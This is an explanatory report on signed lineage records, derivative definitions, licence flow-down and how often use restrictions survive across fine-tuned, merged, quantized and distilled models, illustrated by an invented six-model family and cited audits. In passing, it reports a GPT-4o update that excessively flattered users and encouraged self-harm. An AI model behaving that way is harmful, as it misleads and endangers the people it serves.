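# Signed Lineage Records and Attestation for AI Models: Carrying Usage Restrictions from a Model to Its Derivatives

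## What is supposed to travel with a model when others modify it?

A lineage record is a signed, machine-readable statement that lists the models an AI model descends from, describes the change that produced it, and sets out the terms that apply to it. Researchers have proposed such records because developers often build new models by altering someone else's. The original usually comes with a licence, and sometimes with a list of forbidden uses or the results of safety tests. The altered version often lacks some or all of this material, and people who download it may not know that anything is missing.

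Developers who modify a model copy and alter its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that the model acquires in training and that determine what output it gives for an input. Weights are stored in ordinary files. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download those files, whatever the licence says about how people may use it. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, a website where each model has a repository, a folder for its files and documentation. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on detecting which models descend from which, puts the number of model repositories there at 2.9 million in July 2026.

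### How one model becomes another

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on additional data, usually far less than the original training used, to adapt it to a task, a language or a style of answering. It can change every weight in the model.

An adapter does something similar with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method, a table of weights W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW is the product of two much smaller tables, and training changes only those two. The developer can publish just the small tables, which are useless without the parent model, or add ΔW to W and publish the sum. The sum has the same dimensions as the original table, so no one can tell from its shape that the weights were changed.

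Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case by averaging them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this works only if the models are all fine-tuned versions of the same base. A merged model therefore has at least two parents, which share an ancestor.

To reduce the memory a model needs, quantization rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The quantized model usually behaves much like the original, although its stored weights are different.

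Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass from teacher to student, and the two can have different architectures.

Definitions differ on whether that last case, distillation, counts as descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, told its annotators to count a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, quantizes or merges them. Sharing an architecture or code was not enough, so by that test a distilled student is not derived from its teacher. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation similarly lists four relations between a model and its base (adapter, merge, quantized, finetune) and none for distillation. By contrast, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes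 a documentation template in which developers would declare a teacher model even if they copied no weights, because a student can pick up its teacher's habits of refusal along with its skills.

Chains of derivation can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models. One of these models, IBM's granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, of which thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The other 128 descendants all derive from one of those two, so if both developers left something out of their documentation, all 128 started without it.

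### An invented family

A small made-up family makes the difficulties easier to follow. Suppose that six developers release the following models.

| Model | How its developer made it | Terms its developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch | No use for surveillance, with a flow-down clause |
| B | Fine-tune of A | None of its own |
| C | Fine-tune of A | Non-commercial use only |
| D | Merge of B and C | None of its own |
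| E | Quantized version of D | None of its own |
| F | Student distilled from E's outputs | None of its own |

A flow-down clause requires anyone who redistributes a model or its derivatives to impose the same restrictions on recipients. E should therefore inherit the ban on surveillance through both B and C, and the limit to non-commercial use only through C. E's weights contain no statement of either rule. Whether A's terms apply to F depends on how A's licence defines a derivative.

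### Governance signals

Governance signals are the information meant to govern how people later use a model: licence terms, use restrictions, safety findings, and notices of flaws or withdrawal.

Licence terms set the legal conditions for copying, changing and redistributing a model. Some real licences have a flow-down clause like the one in A's licence. Google's Gemma licence, quoted by Laufer and colleagues, requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient "a copy of this Agreement". A model can also be subject to more than one licence. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models fall under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence terms of their base models.

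Use restrictions list the applications that a developer forbids, such as surveillance, military use or sexual content. Meta includes its restrictions in the Llama licence. Alibaba publishes a separate usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that the models' documentation never mentions it. The models carry standard open-source licences, which grant broad rights without these limits. Someone who copies a Qwen model with its documentation and licence therefore does not copy the restrictions.

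Safety findings are test results, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests or how much it helps an attacker. They carry over to derivatives less neatly than legal terms do. The ban on surveillance binds B's users because A's licence extends to derivatives, but a safety test of A tests only A's weights, and B's are different. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the gap between the model developers evaluated and the models people run widens with each generation.

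*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared seven public fine-tunes from the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's own Instruct version, which is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Across five safety benchmarks, the fine-tunes' scores ranged from 14.2 points below Instruct to 6.2 points above it. The lowest-scoring model had been trained on a content-safety dataset, so a reader of its description would not expect this result. Its starting point may explain part of the gap, since Meta's base model, before instruction training, scored 17.5 points below Instruct. Either way, Instruct's results would have been a poor guide to the other models. A parent model's findings are still worth passing on as a warning of where to look, so long as they stay labelled with the release they describe. Under the template from Chae and colleagues, findings apply to one specific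 release, and whoever modifies the model must update or replace them.

Flaw and withdrawal notices are the hardest to deliver because they are issued after others have already downloaded the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI did this in April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. The developer of an open-weight model can at most notify the people who have it, which requires knowing who they are.

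Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, traced the descendants of PLIP, a medical model that relates images of tissue to text. PLIP's developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images in which the Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues could not establish that any of these were among the 32,000, but they judged the developers' filtering too weak to rule it out. They identified four models built on PLIP. The search took more than 60 hours because they had to read papers and documentation in many different formats, spending at least two hours on each model. They propose machine-readable records of each model's parents so that software could automatically flag models whose parents have known problems, much as the tools programmers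 use to install software libraries already flag those with known security holes.

### Documentation decay

These signals currently travel mostly in the model card, if they travel at all. The model card is a text file in the model's repository that describes the model, its intended uses and its limits. On Hugging Face, it begins with structured fields, including `license` and `base_model`, which names the parent or parents. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting quantized versions in a separate repository and using `base_model` to link to the original. To trace E back to A, a reader has to follow this field to D, then to B or C, then to A, which works only if three different uploaders each filled it in correctly. *modelDNA* describes the arrangement as almost entirely an honour system and cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some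 of those models presumably have no parent.

Chae and colleagues use the term "documentation decay" to describe how safety disclosures become separated from derivative models as people modify and re-release them. They mention the problem in a passage on future work but do not measure it. Their audit of 500 popular model cards examined each card individually and did not compare a derivative model's card with its parent's.

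Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Length is a crude measure, since a short card that links to a thorough one may serve a reader well. Han and Takahashi looked at content instead. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models, kept the 1,298 whose cards contained certain keywords, and had a language model judge what each card documented. It found a description of the task in 1,067 cards and any safety-related intent or measure in 147, or 5.5% of all the derivatives. For derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the share was nearly 10%. The keyword filter may have excluded some good cards, but the bar for "safety-related" seems to have been low, since in their list of models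 chosen for testing, one whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals counts as having a safety note. These findings show that someone who picks a derivative at random will probably find no safety information on its card, though they don't prove that a particular warning on a parent's card disappeared from the child's.

Some of the missing information was never on any model card. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem", which arises when a developer trains on text generated by another model, or uses another model to grade answers, and does not disclose it. A user of F might notice that it refuses certain requests but be unable to tell whether F's developer chose this or it came from E.

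As a remedy, they call for machine-readable schemas, so that software can read a model's heritage and safety disclosures without a person interpreting free text. They also want developers to sign model cards cryptographically, and platforms to offer interfaces that carry heritage information forward through each round of fine-tuning and redistribution, which would no longer depend on every uploader's diligence. The proposal takes up a single sentence in their paper and leaves the design entirely open.

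### What a signature adds

Signing starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the hash changes, and similar files do not have similar hashes. A manifest lists all of a model's files with the hash of each. Anyone can compute a hash, so a manifest alone does not show who wrote it. To add a digital signature, the signer signs the manifest with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the manifest and that nobody has edited it since.

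An attestation applies the same technique to a claim. A's developer might sign the statement "we tested the model with this hash for cyber-attack skills and obtained these results". The signature establishes who made the statement but not whether it is true, since a careless or dishonest developer can sign a false one. A transparency log is a public list of signing events from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. A developer who watches the log can discover that a thief has used its key, and a signer cannot easily deny a signature later. The log does not check whether the signed claims are correct either.

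### Three separate questions

Someone who has just downloaded E may want to know whether the file is unaltered, where it came from, and what they are allowed to do with it. A sound answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Hashes and signatures work well for the first. If the hash of the downloaded file matches a manifest that E's developer signed, the file is the one the developer released. The match is not evidence about D, B, C or A, because E's hash is unrelated to theirs.

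Casper and colleagues frame the question of origin as "What model is this?" and how it has been modified since its release. Answering it requires either a trustworthy statement from the people who made each change or a test of the weights. In September 2024, the promoters of Reflection-70B advertised it as a breakthrough fine-tune. According to *modelDNA*, outsiders discredited the claims by comparing its weights with those of other models. A valid signature would not have exposed the problem, because it would only have confirmed that people were downloading what the uploader had posted.

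Whether a use of a model is permitted depends on the model's ancestors, but a list of them is not enough to settle the question. A company that sells surveillance cameras could know that E descends from D, B, C and A and still miss both prohibitions if nobody kept the licences of A and C. The answer can also change while the file stays the same. If A's developer finds a serious flaw and withdraws the model, E's users have a new reason to stop using it, but every hash and signature on E will still verify.

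## Which models count as derived, and what must their makers pass on?

Whether A's ban on surveillance applies to D, E or F depends first on what counts as descending from A. The engineers who trace models and the lawyers who write licences have answered this separately. They mostly agree about fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, but disagree about models trained on another model's outputs.

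### Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution

In 2026 Cisco, the networking and security company, published a definition called the Model Provenance Constitution to accompany its tool for comparing models' weights. Under this definition, two models are related only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Any one of five conditions establishes a link. The table illustrates each condition with the invented family from the previous section.

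| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct descent | Training started from another model's trained weights | B from A |
| Indirect descent | Distillation from a teacher | F from E |
| Mechanical transformation | Quantization, pruning (deleting weights), merging or a change of file format | D from B and C; E from D |
| Identity | An exact copy | A, uploaded again under a new name |
| Transitivity | Any combination of the above | F from A |

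Cisco also lists nine mechanisms that create these links: copying or reformatting, fine-tuning, continued pretraining, derivation with a changed vocabulary, distillation, structural changes that keep inherited weights, quantization and other compression, adapters, and merging.

Under Cisco's definition, eight kinds of resemblance do not make one model a derivative of another. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so Cisco treats the two as unrelated. It also treats Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which differ in size, as unrelated, along with T5 and mT5, which share part of a name but learned from different collections of text. The other exclusions are separate training runs that began from the same random seed, similar designs that different teams reached independently, dimensions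 that happen to match, a shared vocabulary, and a shared training objective. Cisco keeps the definition narrow because, if a shared architecture were enough, a licence on one model would seem to bind every model with that architecture, and audits would produce many false alarms.

Distillation, which copies no weights, is hard to fit into this definition. Cisco includes it as indirect descent but excludes shared training data, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose F's developer never ran E but trained F on a public dataset into which a stranger had copied thousands of E's answers. That could count as distillation or as shared training data. Cisco acknowledges that training on synthetic data makes this distinction less clear and promises to revise the text as practice changes. *Models Don't Have Passports*, another Cisco publication, uses a broader idea, "provenance entanglement",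 in which a model can also inherit synthetic data, reward signals and a tokenizer from other organisations' models.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link:

- documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent and the method
- verification of the weights themselves, by matching hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the derivation
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited

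A similar name or architecture is never enough to show that one model derives from another. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, the two models count as independent. Cisco defends this rule on the grounds that a false link can lead directly to an accusation of licence breach or a security alert, whereas manual review, licence audits or forensic work should eventually catch a missed link.

That rule is sensible for accusations but less convincing for safety notices, where a false alarm takes a few hours to check and a missed descendant stays in use with a known flaw. The rule also favours developers who document nothing, particularly if they distil. Cisco requires weight-level evidence so that people can't hide a model's parent by rewriting its metadata, but a distilled student's weights need not resemble its teacher's. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying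 AI model lineage* (2026) reports that in tests of Cisco's own fingerprinting tool, all four errors in 111 pairs involved extreme changes of architecture, including a 12-layer model distilled to four layers.

### How licences define a derivative

A licence need not follow any engineer's definition. It binds people, if at all, through its own wording.

OpenRAIL-M, a template that the research collaboration BigScience published in 2022, defines derivatives broadly. They include modified versions of the model, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. The definition covers transfer through training on synthetic data from the original. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, use almost the same wording for the Gemma models that preceded Gemma 4, which has a separate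 licence. Google claims no rights in the text that Gemma generates, and that text is not itself a derivative, but a model trained on it to imitate Gemma is.

Anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative, including as an online service, has four duties. They must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with recipients, and tell recipients that the restrictions apply. They must also provide a copy of the terms, mark any files they changed, and, unless they only offer an online service, include a short notice file. The duty to include the restrictions in the next agreement is a flow-down clause in its fullest form, because each distributor must get the next one to agree to them.

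Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) uses the term "derivative works" without defining it. In the US Copyright Act, the term means works that recast, transform or adapt an earlier work. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that model weights don't qualify because they are functional and not expressive. If a court read Meta's licence in the statutory sense, a fine-tune might not be a derivative work. The licence would probably still cover it, because the same clause extends to any product, "including another AI model", that contains Llama materials.

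Distributors of such a model must supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". Those who distribute copies of Llama itself must also include a notice file. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve a model that they release must begin that model's name with "Llama". The naming rule was extended to outputs with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, as the clause-by-clause comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows.

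Meta does not ask distributors to write its use policy into their own terms. It relies on the copy of the licence, which links to the policy, and on a sentence stating that anyone who uses any portion of Llama agrees to the licence. Recipients who don't follow the link can miss restrictions such as one near the end of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the European Union, except end users of products that incorporate them. The two companies also differ on what happens after a breach. When Google terminates the agreement, the other party must delete Gemma and all derivatives in its possession, whereas Meta's termination clause mentions only the Llama materials.

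DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved away from use restrictions. Its earlier licence, which closely follows OpenRAIL-M, let people release derivatives under other licences if these kept at least the same use restrictions, and required them to hold their own users to those restrictions. The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, also requires them to mark changed files and keep attribution notices. A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1*, notes that V2 and V3 came under this licence but R1 came under the MIT licence. DeepSeek's model card for V4 also puts that model's weights under the MIT licence, which only requires people to keep the copyright and permission notice.

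Apache 2.0, a software license that long predates open-weight models, defines a derivative work as one that is based on the original and whose changes amount to an original work of authorship. The license has no use restrictions to pass on, so it matters less whether a model meets this definition.

| Terms | Fine-tunes and merges | Models trained on outputs | What a distributor must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
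| OpenRAIL-M | Covered | Covered if made to perform similarly | Licence copy; use restrictions as an enforceable term; change and attribution notices |
| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Covered | Covered if made to perform similarly | Licence copy; use restrictions as an enforceable term; change notices; notice file |
| Llama 4 licence | Almost certainly covered | Probably the naming rule only | Licence copy; "Built with Llama"; name beginning with "Llama"; notice file with copies of Llama |
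| DeepSeek licence (V2, V3) | Covered | Covered if made to perform similarly | Licence copy; at least the same use restrictions; change and attribution notices |
| MIT (DeepSeek R1, V4) | No definition | Not mentioned | Copyright and permission notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Covered if an original work of authorship | Not mentioned | Licence copy; change and attribution notices |

The MIT licence lets people "merge" copies of the software, but that wording predates model merging. The other licences in the table don't mention merging, so under them a merge has to qualify as a modification of each parent or a work based on it. Drafters could easily be more explicit, as in the OpenAtom Foundation's *OpenAtom Model License*, a Chinese template whose definition lists fine-tuning, quantization and distillation.

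### Two licences applied to D and F

Suppose A's developer had released it under the Gemma terms, with surveillance on the list of prohibited uses. D merges two fine-tunes of A, so it is a modification of A or at least a work based on it. D's developer would have to write the ban on surveillance into D's licence, supply Google's terms and mark the changes. Since D was released with no terms, its developer would be in breach, and so would B's.

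The Llama 4 licence also covers D but places different duties on its developer, who must provide a copy of Meta's agreement, display the "Built with Llama" label and give D a new name. The ban would apply to D's users only through the link to the use policy.

The licences differ on F, which learned from E's outputs and contains none of A's weights. F is probably a derivative under the Gemma terms, and if so, a company that used it for surveillance would be violating them. F's developer could argue that the definition covers models that imitate Gemma, while F imitates E, a merged and compressed model three generations removed from A that might behave quite differently. Google's definition of output includes the output of derivatives, which weakens this argument but doesn't fully refute it.

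Under the Llama 4 licence, the same company would probably be free to use F, because Meta's use policy applies to Llama materials and F contains none. At most, the licence would require F's name to begin with "Llama", and only if text generated by E counts as Llama output. Buyers would then learn something about F's ancestry from its name, but nothing about surveillance.

F descends from A under Cisco's definition, whichever licence applies, provided someone documents the distillation, but not under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A lineage record would therefore have to state what each developer did to help settle whether A's terms apply, so that a reader could check each step against the wording of A's licence.

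### Use policies beside permissive licences

Chae and colleagues audited 500 popular models, and 19.2% of them were Alibaba's Qwen models, which come under Apache 2.0 or MIT with a separate usage policy. The researchers doubt that such a policy binds anyone, because of both the licence and the way people receive the policy.

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute a work, and section 4 sets out all the conditions for redistribution. None of those conditions limits what people do with the work. Someone who meets them already has permission, so a separate web page that forbids surveillance cannot withhold it. Chae and colleagues also cite section 9, which they describe as making acceptance of the licence unnecessary. This appears to be a mistake, because section 9 of Apache 2.0 concerns warranties that a redistributor chooses to offer, and the provision they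 describe is in version 3 of the GNU General Public License. The argument from sections 2 and 4 does not depend on it.

Acceptance still matters because a use policy takes freedoms away, which normally requires people's agreement, or at least clear notice of the terms. An open-source licence can work without their agreement because it gives them permissions they would otherwise lack. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). Only 21.2% of the audited models had a card that referred to a use policy, so for most models a downloader would have had no notice of a policy even if one existed.

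A separate policy can avoid the conflict, as Google's older Gemma terms show. Google also keeps its prohibited uses on another page, but the terms incorporate that page by reference and contain no unconditional grant that it could contradict. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 in a similar way, attaching the use policy as an exhibit and adding explicit rules on distillation. The result could no longer be an open-source licence in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, does not allow them to discriminate between fields of use. The court decisions that Chae and colleagues rely on concern websites and ordinary software, so one can only predict how a judge would treat Qwen's policy.

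### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

Even terms written into the licence may be hard to enforce. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examine this under US law, starting with copyright because open-source licensing depends on it. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who have never heard of the owner. A licence grants permission on conditions, and anyone who ignores them loses that permission. If there is no copyright in the weights, the licensor has no such permission to withdraw.

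Henderson and Lemley think there is usually no copyright in a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights may be just that. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also unreadable ones and zeros, but Henderson and Lemley argue that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody writes a model's weights in any form. They also don't think the developer can claim copyright in the weights based on the training data, most of which belongs to other people. The code that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can replace it with other code.

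Chae and colleagues find this argument about how courts ought to rule persuasive, but they note that there is no settled precedent. The prominent AI copyright rulings of 2025 don't determine whether a developer owns the model that training produces, because they concern the material used to train it. McCabe discusses *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which federal judges in California found that training on copyrighted books was fair use, and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a judge in Delaware rejected that defence for a legal research tool.

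Without copyright, the licensor has to rely on contract, which requires agreement. Henderson and Lemley describe three situations that the Ninth Circuit distinguished in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Terms generally bind people who have to click to accept them, but not when they are merely posted somewhere on the site. Sign-in pages that mention nearby that terms apply fall in between. Whether anyone reads the terms makes little difference, and Newman and Sawicki observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) that very few people do.

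Meta's official repositories meet the strictest of these standards. On the page for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), people must complete a form, with the licence attached, before they can download the weights. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms altered or removed, and someone who downloads one of these copies never clicks to accept the original terms. The Gemma terms purport to bind anyone who uses the weights, regardless of where they got them. A court would probably still ask whether that person had any reason to know about the terms.

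A's ban becomes harder to enforce with each generation. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If B's developer clicked to accept A's licence, A's developer can sue B's developer for releasing B without the ban. D's developer took B from a page that showed no terms and has promised A's developer nothing. E's and F's developers are even further removed from any agreement with A's developer. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later owners of a physical object or a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps where there may be no property for the restriction to attach to.

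A valid contract can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, even when the material has no copyright protection. Appeals courts disagree about how far this rule, called preemption, applies to contracts. In the invented family, A's ban on surveillance restricts what people use the model for and protects an interest other than control over copying, so Henderson and Lemley would give it a better chance than most terms. C's limit to non-commercial use looks more like ordinary copyright licensing. They expect it to survive in courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision that upheld a similar limit on a database, but to be at risk in the appeals court that covers New York. They would expect bans on training competing models to fare worst.

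No one will know how much of this analysis is right until someone sues. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. A year later, McCabe, writing mainly about contracts for AI services, still describes billions of dollars as changing hands under provisions that courts have not examined. He wants judges to look harder at contracts that give a vendor exclusive control over something copyright law deliberately leaves unowned. Developers have reason to hesitate before suing, because many trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

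### Contract, platforms and reputation

One argument for keeping use restrictions despite all this is that contracts do reach some people. A company that downloads a model from its developer's official page has usually accepted the terms, has assets worth suing for, and may prefer to comply even if it would win in court. Flow-down clauses are meant to extend that group. If every distributor complied, a chain of contracts would run from A to E with no need for copyright. The chain fails at the first person who leaves the terms out, as B's developer did. A lineage record that delivered A's licence to everyone who downloaded E would partly fix this, because they could no longer plausibly claim to have had no notice. But the record would not create a copyright, and it is doubtful that notice alone would amount to agreement.

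Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare and propose several measures that don't depend on them. Platforms could require people to acknowledge the use policy and safety disclosures before downloading a model, and could remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. Users could report violations. Well-documented models could receive badges or better placement in search results. Platform enforcement is the most practical of the replies because a platform can act against a copy without proving who owns the weights or who agreed to what, but it doesn't affect copies held elsewhere.

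Reputational pressure works on people who care about their reputation. Henderson and Lemley cite research finding that people feel obliged to keep to contracts, even unenforceable ones, and they note that machine-learning researchers tend to take licence terms seriously. They see a drawback in this. The use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids circumventing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so it may deter someone who wants to test the model's safeguards while someone with bad intentions ignores it. They would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly. A statute against a particular kind of surveillance would bind the camera company whichever of A, E or F it ran, and whether or not anyone had kept the licence.

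## How often do restrictions survive from one model to the next?

No one has measured directly how often a use restriction reaches the people who download a derived model. Researchers have mostly compared licence labels, the values that uploaders enter in the `license` field of a model card on Hugging Face. On that evidence, restrictive licences often disappear at the first step. About half of the models made directly from Google's Gemma family have no licence label, and others have one that permits almost any use. The most striking figures in this literature, such as survival rates below 7%, describe what happens between training datasets, models and the applications that use them, not between parent and child models.

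### How many models have restrictions to pass on

Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 referred to a use policy. Eighty-nine of those 106 had a custom licence that included the restrictions, such as Meta's Llama licence, and the other 17 were Gemma models, whose restrictions are on a separate page. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223) and MIT (63), covered 307 of the 500 models. These licences allow any use, so most of the audited models had no use restriction in their licence for a fine-tuner to drop.

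More cards (376) had safety-specific fields, but many of the statements that Chae and colleagues read were general disclaimers that described no tests, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. They also found almost no relation between the number of safety-related keywords on a card and downloads (R² below 0.01).

Restrictions are becoming more common among the models people download most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows that licences allowing any use are losing their share of downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies. But licence labels tend to become less restrictive as models are turned into derivatives.

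### Licence labels from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The child's label differed from its parent's in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. They call this percentage the mutation rate.

For each pair of licences among the 20 most common, they then checked whether models more often changed from the first to the second or the reverse. They looked for a single ranking in which as many of these directions as possible ran from a higher place to a lower one. If the changes were random, no ranking could fit much more than half of them. The best one fitted 132 of 140 directions and 84% of individual changes. The first eight licences in it all limit use: Gemma's, four versions of Llama's, two from the OpenRAIL family and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. MIT comes ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. When the label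 on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has any use restrictions, such as Gemma's ban on sexually explicit content. Not every change down the ranking removes conditions, since Apache 2.0 ranks above the stricter GNU General Public License.

The 15% rate is an average over all parents, and it may sound low because most of them have permissive licences with few restrictions to lose. It also seems to leave out children with no label, which are the larger problem. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 908,449 models with at least one declared parent or child and broke the results down by how the child was made.

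| Type of link | Parents with no licence | Children with no licence | Links where a permissive label replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Merge | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantization | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |

About a quarter of real fine-tunes, like B in the invented family, have no terms of their own. The gap between parents and children is widest for adapters, but it may do the least harm there, because anyone who runs a separately published adapter also has to obtain the parent and has a chance to see its licence. The gap matters more once someone merges the adapter into the parent's weights and publishes the combined model.

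The last column understates how often restrictions are lost, because its percentages are shares of all links, including those where the parent's licence was permissive. A developer who sets restrictions would rather know what share of restricted models' children keep the restrictions, but Han and colleagues do not report that as a single figure. Their closest evidence is a diagram of licences over successive generations, from which they conclude that half of the Gemma family's children lose their licence label in the first derivation. Some of the rest switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, so probably fewer than half keep the Gemma label. The diagram leaves out merges, where labels are missing most often.

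Han and colleagues also wrote rules to detect restrictive terms that an ancestor has and a descendant lacks. These rules flagged 119,898 models, or 13.2% of all models, not just those with a restricted ancestor. Their headline figure, that 55.46% of models have some compliance risk, is less informative because most of those cases are missing, unknown or inconsistent labels.

The card for the merged model NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 lists three parents, but the model has 19 ancestors. They include Meta's Llama 3 and two models limited to non-commercial use, one of which also has a share-alike licence that requires derivatives to keep the same terms. To find all this by hand, a user would have to open every ancestor's page, and would succeed only if every uploader had named the right parents.

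All these figures rely on uploaders to declare a model's parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named a base model. Uploaders who leave out a parent may well also tend to leave out its licence, in which case the real losses are larger. The figures also give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with a million downloads, so they describe the typical repository better than the typical user's experience.

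### Missing licence texts and notices

Permissive licences have few conditions, and developers often fail to meet even those. For *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues searched the repositories of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause for the full licence text and a copyright notice. They found the text in 171 (4.2%) and both items in 132 (3.2%). Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven (1.5%) had both. By comparison, 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub had both.

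The search covered only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README. Full scans of 364 model repositories showed that it missed every licence in just 2.2% of them, so the search method does not explain the result.

Missing license files make compliance hard for the next developer, because someone who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model cannot preserve a notice that was never in the repository. It is less clear whether the permission itself is in doubt. Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that its scope is ambiguous without the license text. But an owner who picks "apache-2.0" from a list has at least signalled an intention to let others use the model. A missing ban on surveillance seems a more serious defect, because users have no sign that the ban exists.

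The researchers also checked whether applications using the few models that had both items kept the copyright notice. Only 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application (5.75%) preserved it. The test ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise required identical text, so it would have missed a reworded notice. The researchers did not run the same test on child models.

### From datasets to applications

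*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, is the largest study of longer chains. It traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub application that loads the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because it counts vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, and some of these may stand for real custom licences.

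A tenth of the datasets with no declared licence account for 89.5% of the links in which a model with a declared licence was trained on a dataset without one. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of images, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it do.

That left 87,639 chains with a declared licence at all three stages. The researchers sorted licences into categories and checked whether the dataset's category reappeared at the application. Permissive licences did so 95.1% of the time. Every category with more demanding obligations survived in under 7% of cases, including share-alike terms, which survived in 739 of 15,678. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a programmer can choose the same kind of licence as the dataset's without knowing anything about the dataset.

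Licences written specifically for AI, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, survived from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind. Of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence, 314 do not declare one in the same category. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that no record of the prohibited uses survives in those 314.

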